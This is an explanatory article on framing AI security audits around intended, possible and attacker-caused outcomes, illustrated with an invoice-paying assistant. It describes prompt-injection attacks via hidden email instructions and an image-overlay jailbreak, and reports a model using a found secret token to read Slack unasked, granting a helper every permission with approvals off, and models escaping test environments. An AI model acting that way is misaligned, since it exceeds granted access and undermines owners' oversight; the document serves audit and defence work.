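# Defining the objective of an AI security audit: what a system is meant to do, what it can do, and what an attacker can make it do

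## What an AI security audit is and the three questions it can ask

An AI security audit examines an AI system against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. The system might be a chatbot on a bank's website, a programming tool that edits and runs code, or an assistant that handles a company's invoices. These people (customers, insurers, investors, regulators) mostly did not help build the system and cannot inspect it themselves. The practice draws on financial auditing and computer security. Because it is new, auditors, developers and standards bodies still use some of its main terms differently.

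An auditor can ask whether a system does what its owner means it to do, what the system can do at all, or what an attacker could use it to do. These questions call for different evidence, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Audits and the tests inside them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit in terms of verification, evaluation and assessment. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines evidence to assure others that stated information is accurate, or that an organisation meets the standards that apply to it. "Frontier AI auditing"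 is the paper's name for a demanding version of this, aimed at developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Independent outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

This definition requires something to audit against. Brundage and colleagues observe that if a company claims only that it "thought about safety", confirming the claim tells outsiders very little, so they want auditors to apply laws, standards and good industry practice as well. They also want auditors to look at whole organisations. They use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component examined in isolation.

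Their proposal excludes companies that only deploy models built by others, and leaves each deployment to a separate assessment. An AI security audit in the ordinary sense is narrower than frontier AI auditing because it examines a particular system, but wider because the system's owner may never have trained a model.

Audits also differ in how much confidence they deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from lower ones where the auditor relies on information from the company to a top one where the auditor could rule out significant deception. They judge the upper two infeasible at present. They also want every finding to be reported with its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

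Most of the evidence in an audit comes from tests. A benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, often with a second language model as the grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, and then to define the "construct", the specific ability they want to measure. That definition limits what anyone can claim from the scores. A good score shows that the model reached a certain level on those tasks under those settings, provided it had not already seen the tasks in training. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have prompted it badly. Elicitation, the work of drawing out the performance a model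 is capable of, is meant to make the second explanation less likely.

The Network's guidance excludes adversarial testing as a different activity, along with propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is similarly modest about benchmarks. Its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published for comment in January 2026, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and says they cannot meet every objective.

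Penetration testing comes from ordinary computer security. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes evaluators who mimic real-world attacks, often on live systems and data, using real attackers' tools. They mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. Brundage and colleagues point out that if the testers get in easily, the defences are unlikely to stop a real attacker of similar skill and effort, but if they fail, a real attacker might still succeed, especially one with a state's resources. Several of NIST's definitions add that testers work under specific constraints, so whether they get in also depends on what the rules allow them to try.

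Red teaming is looser. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had run more than 80 operations by October 2024. Its members emulate attacks on complete products, and sometimes they play an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident. They analyse each case by system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that this differs from benchmarking because a red team can look for kinds of harm beyond the already defined ones that a benchmark measures.

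In one of their cases, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal acts, but often complied when the testers laid malicious instructions over a picture. This result shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but not how often anyone outside the test would use this method or whether it is the only one.

None of these tests is an audit. A break-in during a penetration test becomes an audit finding only when the auditor can name the criterion it breaches.

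### From a model to a system that can pay

A model is a trained network that takes input and returns output. It can send a message or spend money only as part of a system, which combines the model with its instructions, filters, data sources, tools, permissions and surrounding software. A tool is a function the model can call to read data or to act. A permission sets what the system may do with a tool, such as which mailbox it may open or how much money it may transfer. A system is an agent when its model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that "agent" has no settled definition but uses a similar working description: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf.

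A company's assistant might read its mail, look up invoices, and pay up to $500 at a time without approval, at most four times a day. The model inside it might be the same one that helps someone else write short stories. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this point with a model that could assist with creative writing or summarise patient records, where a failure would matter far more. In the company's assistant, the tools and permissions allow the model's text to trigger payments.

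People often confuse the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", which name two kinds of attack on such a system. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an employee might coax the assistant's model into explaining how to forge a cheque. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker need not be a user. For example, a stranger might email the company an invoice and hide an instruction to pay it at once in the message, perhaps in white text on a white background.

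Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, reproduced in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to subvert a model's safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines the developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text in one prompt. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more broadly, to include both "direct" injection, in which the user types the malicious text, and "indirect" injection, in which the instructions are planted in web pages, documents or tool outputs. Readers of audit reports therefore have to check which usage the auditor followed, because a test of direct injection alone would miss malicious instructions in a stranger's email, the obvious danger for an assistant that reads incoming mail.

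### Why it matters who asked

Suppose the assistant pays $480 to an account because of an instruction in a stranger's email. This is a breach, because the company's owner did not ask for the payment. If the owner had asked for it, the bank's record would be the same: $480, under the limit, paid through the same tool by software with permission to pay. Nobody could therefore identify the breach from the payment alone.

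The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, was stored in a directory called SYSX, along with the billing file. Staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

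The user did not need to break into anything. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence for its home directory, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He called such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it holds legitimate authority and someone else gets it to use that authority for their own ends. Hardy also found that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence.

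Tymshare's first repair let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred what computer scientists call a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the user's own output file, and the compiler would hold another for its statistics. A bare file name would no longer open anything. ("Capability" in this sense has nothing to do with what an AI model is able to do.)

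The company's assistant is in the compiler's position because it holds the company's authority to pay and takes in text from people who lack that authority. The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler, because the owner's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Training a model to put instructions ahead of data, or marking the data for it, attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. The news site The Record quoted the post's author as expecting prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

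That judgement is about models, but the software around a model can track what the model does not. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL, which converts the user's command into restricted code and records where each piece of data came from, to stop text from an untrusted source from taking over the command.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted inputs should not influence trusted results. Applied strictly, that requirement would prevent the assistant from doing its job, because a supplier's email is an outside input and the company wants a genuine invoice to influence what it pays. The owner has to decide which influence is acceptable, from whom and under what conditions.

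### Three sets of outcomes

The three questions are easier to tell apart if each is treated as a set of outcomes. All three sets describe the same configuration of the system, meaning its model, instructions, tools and limits. Each outcome records both what happened and who caused it.

- I is the set of outcomes the owner authorises.
- C is the set of outcomes the system can produce on some input, whether or not anyone intended them.
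- A(t) is the set of outcomes that a particular attacker, t, can cause.

The security findings are the outcomes in A(t) that are not in I. This comparison works because each outcome includes its cause. If an outcome were only "$480 leaves the account", it would be in I, because the owner sometimes asks for that payment, and the audit would miss the theft.

Suppose the payment service itself enforces the $500 limit, the owner is content to let any incoming email trigger an invoice lookup, and the assistant follows hidden instructions. For a stranger who can only send email, some outcomes would be classified as follows.

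| Outcome | In I | In C | In A(stranger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a $480 payment on a valid invoice, and the assistant makes it | yes | yes | no |
| A stranger's email prompts the assistant to look up an invoice | yes | yes | yes |
| A stranger's email prompts the assistant to pay $480 into the stranger's account | no | yes | yes |
| The owner asks for a payment, and the assistant misreads the invoice and pays the wrong supplier | no | yes | no |
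| The assistant pays $5,000 without approval | no | no | no |

Only the third row is a security finding against this attacker. The fourth is a fault the owner would want to know about, but no attacker caused it. An outcome can also be in I but outside C, such as paying a valid invoice in a file format the assistant cannot open. The system then falls short of its purpose without endangering anybody.

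In the table, everything in A(stranger) is also in C. The same holds for any attacker t who controls only inputs: A(t) ⊆ C. The assistant's input consists of staff requests, incoming mail, invoice records and replies from tools. Even when an attacker writes part of it, the whole is still an input the system could receive. C contains everything the system can produce on some input, so it includes whatever the attacker brings about.

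The argument assumes that the configuration stays fixed and that the attacker works through the assistant. Someone with a stolen administrator's password could raise the limit from $500 to $50,000, and the resulting payments would belong to the C of a configuration the auditor never measured. Someone who found a flaw in the payment service could send $5,000 through it without giving the assistant any input. For attackers like these, A(t) can include outcomes outside the measured C. Even an attacker confined to email may cause outcomes the auditor missed, because a test tries only a sample of inputs and so finds fewer outcomes than the true C contains.

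Where a limit is enforced also matters. If the $500 ceiling were only a sentence in the model's instructions, some input might cause the model to ignore it, and the $5,000 payment would then belong to C.

The notation is only an organising device, and nobody can list all the members of these sets. The sets also don't record how likely or how harmful an outcome is. A model's output varies from run to run, but an outcome belongs to A(t) whether the attack that produces it works once in a thousand attempts or every time. A theft of $5 and a theft of $500 each count as one member.

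These distinctions help sort evidence. A capability benchmark samples C, usually for the model alone. A penetration test samples A(t), with the tester acting as t. Neither can establish I, which the owner has to provide, preferably in writing. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a partly similar division in NIST's ARIA evaluation programme: model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red teaming probes adversarial use, and field testing observes people using the system in realistic conditions.

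People disagree about which of the sets an audit should be built around. One position is that the auditor should check the system against I, what its owner authorised. Another is that the auditor should measure C, everything the system can do. A third is that the auditor should specify an attacker and find out what is in A(t), what that attacker can make the system do. Whichever set is chosen, there is also disagreement about whether testing the model alone can reveal enough about a system that acts.

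## The case for checking a system against what it is meant to do

Suppose a supplier emails a company's invoice assistant about an unpaid bill, and the assistant replies with the date on which the company plans to pay. One auditor reports this as a leak of financial information. Another thinks suppliers should get this kind of answer. The auditors agree about what happened, so more testing would not settle their disagreement. They need the assistant's owner to state what it may tell suppliers.

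The main reason for building an audit around I, the set of outcomes the owner authorises, is that it gives the auditor criteria to judge the system against. *Government Auditing Standards*, the manual that the US Government Accountability Office publishes for auditors of public bodies, lists criteria, condition, cause and effect as the four elements of a finding. The condition is what the auditor observed, and the criteria are what should have been the case. Without criteria, the auditor has only an observation, which the owner can dismiss.

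It also matters that the owner writes the criteria before the audit, because an owner who decides what was intended after seeing the results can claim that any embarrassing result was intended. Writing them in advance protects the owner too, because the auditor can't fail the system for breaking a rule that nobody had stated.

Auditors of ordinary software face the same problem. In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, a November 2026 interview in Help Net Security, the GitHub security researcher Peter Stöckli explains how his team uses AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in code. Before the agents examine the code, they list the software's components, entry points and user actions, and for most of these they record what the software is meant to do. Stöckli gives the example of a method (a callable piece of code) that executes commands. Executing commands may be the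 library's purpose. The method is a vulnerability only if it executes commands as an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can flow into it.

The same code can be a feature in one library and a flaw in another, depending on what each library is meant to do. An auditor who ignored purpose would have to report the code in both libraries or in neither.

Stöckli's rule needs an addition when the audited system is an AI agent. A programming assistant is meant to run commands, and it is also meant to read web pages and strangers' code, so untrusted text can reach the command function while it is working as intended. If the owner records only that "the assistant may run commands", an attack that used this route would count as intended behavior. The owner also has to record who may cause a command to run, and for what purpose.

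### How the Common Criteria turn a purpose into tests

The most developed method for this comes from product security. The Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, set out how independent laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The laboratory works from a document called a security target, which the product's developer usually writes. An evaluation of the invoice assistant would run roughly as follows.

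1. **Target of evaluation.** The developer identifies the exact product and version, and says where its boundary lies. The target might include the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that joins them, and leave out the payment service.
2. **Assumptions.** The developer states what must be true of the surroundings, for example that the payment service enforces the $500 limit. Evaluators take the assumptions as true and do not test them.
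3. **Threats.** The developer says who might attack, what they would do and what they would harm. Here, a stranger who can only send email gets the assistant to pay the stranger's account.
4. **Security objectives.** The developer says what will counter each threat. The assistant must pay only when an employee has approved the payment, and the surroundings must supply the $500 limit. The developer then turns the assistant's objectives into detailed requirements, mostly from a standard catalogue, which leaves less room for argument about wording.
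5. **Functional tests.** The developer usually tests that the security functions work as specified. Evaluators check those tests, repeat some of them and add their own. An approved payment should go through, and an unapproved one should not.
6. **Vulnerability analysis.** Evaluators look for ways to defeat the requirements and try them on the product. The standard has five grades of this work, and the higher grades require the product to withstand stronger attackers.

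Evaluators grade an attack by adding up points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, the attacker's knowledge of the product, the opportunity for access, and the equipment. In version 3.1 of the accompanying evaluation method, a total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed. The next bands are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19) and "high" (20 to 24).

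An attacker could probably prepare the invoice with a hidden instruction within a day (0 points), using public information (0) and an ordinary computer (0), with unlimited chances to send email (0). Some proficiency might help (3), which brings the total to 3, so an assistant that followed the instruction would fail at every grade. A different attack that took an expert (6) three weeks (4) and needed restricted design documents (3) would score 13. At the two lowest grades, the evaluators would record a residual vulnerability and could still pass the assistant, but at the third grade the same attack would make it fail.

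These point values are conventions, and they suit language models less well than products that behave the same way every time. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, the evaluator has to decide how much time and opportunity the attacker needs for the other 999. Even so, the method ties the verdict to a stated level of attacker strength, so the reader can see what the evaluators assumed.

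Under the Common Criteria, functional tests confirm that the product's features work, and evaluators then attack the product. This answers the common complaint that specification-based auditing only confirms that features work.

The assumptions are the weak point. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate at the fourth of the standard's seven assurance levels. It was evaluated against a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a class of products, written by the US National Security Agency. The profile assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and it called for protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. A buyer who took the certificate as evidence that Windows 2000 could resist determined attackers on the internet would have misread it. The profile excluded the attackers many buyers cared about most, even though the vendor hadn't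 written it.

### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also starts from a system's "intended purpose". This is the use intended by the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name), including the context and conditions given in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider's risk management must cover both this purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

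This stops a provider from avoiding foreseeable problems by narrowing the system's stated purpose. If a company sells a tool for ranking job applications and can foresee that managers will let it reject applications they haven't read, the company can't dismiss that risk by writing "for advice only" in the manual.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics. The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err and tampering with training data. An auditor could therefore treat a successful attack as a breach of Article 15 even if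 the provider's specification never mentioned attackers. The meaning of "appropriate" is still open to dispute, and the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards that would make such words measurable were not ready.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, though its owner could adopt Article 15 as a voluntary criterion.

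General-purpose models are harder to fit into this scheme, because a model that can write stories, check contracts and operate software has no single purpose to check it against. Article 55 therefore bases its duties on the harm a model could cause. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The article does not itself require an outside auditor. Its testing duties concern the model, so a company that connects the model to its bank account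 can't rely on the developer's tests to cover the payments.

### Who writes the yardstick in Illinois and Washington

Recent American measures bring in outside auditors but let the companies under audit set much of the standard they are audited against. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts it with the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires independent audits. Under the Illinois Act, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The first audits are due in 2028.

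The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten matters, including the security of unreleased models and the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer defines those thresholds. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

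NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this a relatively modest audit, because it verifies compliance with the developer's own framework and does not evaluate what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. That is mostly right, though the bill also requires the developer to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, whatever its framework says. A developer that set its danger threshold very high, and kept to it, could satisfy the part of the audit that checks compliance with its framework. It could also change the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would at least let the public see the change.

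The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the companies even more discretion. President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

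The text does not define whose intention counts, but it most naturally means the company's. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the aim as confidence that the technology works "in the way that we intend". An auditor could truthfully report that a monitoring system runs as designed even if its designers had set it to watch for the wrong thing.

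Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's wording is vague on these points.

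CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards are due.

The wording has also changed. In the accord, the companies promised that their models would not hack or access technical systems in "unintended" ways, but the White House's December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. A developer can expect behaviour it does not intend. Several companies' models broke out of their test environments over the summer, so some kinds of unauthorised access are no longer very surprising.

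External standards for AI audits are beginning to appear. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the organisation AIUC, which combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical testing of AI agents and quarterly retesting. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California enacted laws in October to create a validation process for AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent third-party evaluation. California's process may help establish who is fit to audit, but even well-qualified auditors need criteria to audit against.

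### Behaviour specifications as statements of intent

Some developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. An auditor can use these documents as statements of intent, but not as evidence that a model behaves as described. OpenAI has cautioned that its models do not fully reflect the Model Spec.

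Under the Model Spec, text in a quoted document or a tool's output, such as the stranger's email, has no authority by default. Under the constitution, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat those instructions as information to consider when deciding how to act on the guidance of the people it works for.

It is hard to score a test against a rule such as "the assistant must not obey strangers". Suppose a stranger writes, "Please look up invoice 1043 and confirm the amount", and the assistant looks it up. One careful auditor could conclude that it obeyed a stranger, while another could conclude that it noted the request and did what its owner would want an invoice assistant to do. Running the test a thousand times would give them a precise count of these events but would not resolve their disagreement about how to classify them.

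In another email, an attacker poses as a real supplier and mentions that the supplier's bank details have changed, but gives no instruction. The assistant updates the record and pays the next genuine invoice, $480, into the attacker's account. It has treated the email as information, as the documents specify. An auditor might say that the assistant should have been more sceptical, but neither document defines how sceptical it should be, so the auditor would have to decide.

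The owner can write testable rules: *The assistant may look up an invoice in response to any email. It may pay only when a named employee has approved the payee, the account number and the amount in the payment system.* An auditor can send hostile emails, compare every payment with the approval records and count the mismatches. A payment to the false bank details would now count as a mismatch, and the auditor would report it as a finding.

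Not all of an owner's intent can be reduced to rules like this. Anthropic's constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules because rules often don't cover new situations. That may well be a sensible way to train a model, but it leaves an auditor with too few criteria to check against. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of companies can't know their suppliers or approval procedures, so each owner has to write the missing criteria.

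### When nobody wrote down the bad outcome

The main objection to this approach is that a system can meet its specification and still be dangerous. Suppose a stranger emails the assistant to ask what a rival supplier charges, and the assistant looks up the rival's invoices and sends back the prices. The first of its two rules allows the lookup, and the second doesn't apply because the assistant made no payment. Every functional test based on these rules would pass, even though the assistant had emailed the company's confidential prices to a stranger. Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way, because nobody had thought about the billing file.

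A defender of specifications can answer that anything the owner has not authorised is forbidden. The owner never authorised the assistant to disclose prices, so the disclosure lies outside I and counts as a finding. This settles how to classify the leak once somebody has seen it, but testers who work from the written rules will test lookups and payments, and will have no reason to look for disclosed prices.

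A better answer is to write the bad outcomes and the attackers into the specification. Lawmakers already do a version of this. The Illinois bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It also specifies the model's conduct: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the British government, lists documenting and monitoring prohibited cases among its measures against misuse.

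The assistant's owner could write that no outsider may learn one supplier's prices through the assistant, and could define the attacker as a stranger with an email account and a week to work. The evaluators then know what must not happen and who is trying to make it happen. They can search for any route, as they do in a Common Criteria vulnerability analysis, so nobody has to predict the attack. This answers the objection for harms that somebody has thought of.

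A list of prohibited outcomes is less useful against harms that fall just outside its wording. If attackers used one trick to steal $480 from each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $4.8 million, far below the Illinois threshold. That threshold suits a law about catastrophes, but a company that borrowed the definition for its own audit would miss most of what could go wrong with its assistant. An owner who wants a favourable report can also keep the list short. Desai warns that if major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

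The reply fails for harms that nobody has thought of. Sotiropoulos uses the term "excessive agency" for cases where a system can decide or do things outside its intended scope. To find it, an auditor has to know both what the system is meant to do and what it can do, and a specification supplies only the first. If a developer gave the assistant a tool for changing its own payment limit and forgot to remove it, checking against the owner's rules will not reveal the tool unless somebody also examines what the assistant can do.

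## The case for measuring what a system can do

A forgotten tool for raising the assistant's payment limit is dangerous whether or not anyone meant the assistant to have it, because the owner's intentions help an auditor classify an outcome but don't prevent it. This is the main reason to build an audit around C, everything the system can do.

Measuring C would also save the auditor from guessing every misuse, because an attacker who controls only inputs can't cause an outcome outside C. If the auditor can establish that the assistant cannot pay more than $500 at a time, that limit holds for strangers who send email, dishonest employees who type requests, attackers nobody has thought of, and accidents. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for such "inability" arguments, which covers how to show that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities.

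An inability argument requires an upper limit on what the system can do, but most tests establish only a lower limit, because failing a task doesn't prove that the model can't do it.

### Skill and access

The word "capability" covers both a model's skill and the access its system gives it. Skill is what the model can work out, such as how to find a flaw in a program or imitate a supplier's writing. Access is what the system lets the model reach through its tools, permissions and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that other software accepts as proof of identity). A mediocre model with an administrator's password can delete a database by mistake, which a brilliant model that can only read one folder can't do. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about programming tools: an agent that can change security-sensitive code presents a different risk from one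 that only reads and summarises code.

Separating the two helps with the upper limit. Let F be the outcomes that testers have managed to produce, and let R be the outcomes that a perfectly skilled model could produce with the system's access. Then

F ⊆ C ⊆ R.

More testing can enlarge F, but testers never know how much of C they have missed. R is easier to determine, because people built the access and can inspect it. An auditor may not know whether any email would trick the assistant into paying a stranger $480, but can check that the payment service would accept that payment and reject one for $5,000. The $480 payment therefore belongs in R and the $5,000 payment doesn't, however capable the model is.

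This works only if the model can't gain access that the auditor left out of R. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking the user. The model could reach the token from the start, so Slack belonged in R, but an auditor who listed only the model's official tools would have missed it. OpenAI also judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, so the auditor of such a model has to allow for flaws in the software that enforces the limits.

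### Comparing declared access with actual access

The owner of an assistant can usually list what it is allowed to access. The auditor compares this list with what the running system can actually do and reports the differences.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives a workable definition of what an agent can actually do. An agent's "effective authority" at a given moment is the set of operation–resource pairs it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. "Delete" and "supplier records" would be one such pair. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents and often holds its own credentials.

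*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding these pairs by inspecting the authority of the running process instead of relying on the architecture diagram. The auditor lists every destructive action the agent can take without a new human decision, including actions through other services, ways of creating new credentials, and interfaces that change the rules. The auditor then checks whether any identity available to the agent can delete both the main data and its backups. If one can, the owner should separate that authority before working on prompts or filters.

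A list of the files a system can read does not show everything it can do. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and observe that ordinary access control governs only data access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. When the assistant emailed a rival's prices to a stranger, it used two permissions that look harmless when listed separately, one to read every supplier's invoices and one to email anyone.

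For the invoice assistant, the comparison might come out like this.

| Resource | Declared access | Actual access |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | up to $500 each, four a day | the same, enforced by the payment service |
| Payment limit | none | a tool left over from development can raise it |
| Mail | the invoices mailbox | a token opens every mailbox in the company |
| Supplier records | read | read, edit and delete, including backups |

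Because of the leftover tool, the assistant can lose the entire account balance through payments in a day, while the owner believes the most it can lose is $2,000. The auditor found this without writing any hostile emails.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) states the underlying rule formally. If D is the authority someone has delegated to an agent and E is its effective authority, then E ⊆ D must always hold. When one agent passes work to another, D can include only what every link in the chain allows. If the assistant may spend $500 and hands a job to a second agent with permission to spend $200, the second agent's limit for that job is $200, even if it may spend more on other jobs. *Agent-ZTA* counts in E only what the agent is authorised to do at that moment, so an auditor looking for forgotten tools needs the wider definition, which covers everything the agent can cause.

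An audit result goes out of date when the system changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes how adding a software component and editing a configuration file, both permitted changes, can together open a network path that nobody granted. A reviewer who approved each change separately would see nothing wrong, so the auditor has to examine the system with both changes in place.

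Sometimes an agent changes what a system can do. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge code. Astra enabled every available action on the helper's chat, source-control and task-system connections, and turned off approval for individual actions. An auditor who relied on the user's request would have had the wrong list of what the helper could do.

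### Drawing out a model's skill

Measuring skill requires elicitation, which means giving the model a good harness (the software that supplies its tools, memory and repeated turns), clear instructions, a generous budget and enough attempts. Testers also tend to switch off safeguards, because a model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. OpenAI says that AISI disabled one model's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity, to measure its underlying capability.

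The number of attempts matters because an attacker who can easily retry may need to succeed only once. Testers often report "pass@k", which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

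The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a run of failures. Twelve failures out of twelve are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 22%. A tester would need about 300 consecutive failures to bring that figure below 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to the harness, instructions and budget used. A bug in the test software could also have caused the failures.

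Test budgets usually cap an agent's turns, time, money or tokens, which are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI says that extra budget rarely changed results until recently, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. But in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the caps changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. The institute tested models on seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The article explains that if a tester stops an agent while its score is still climbing, the score is only a minimum.

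AISI's Zero Energy test is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes.

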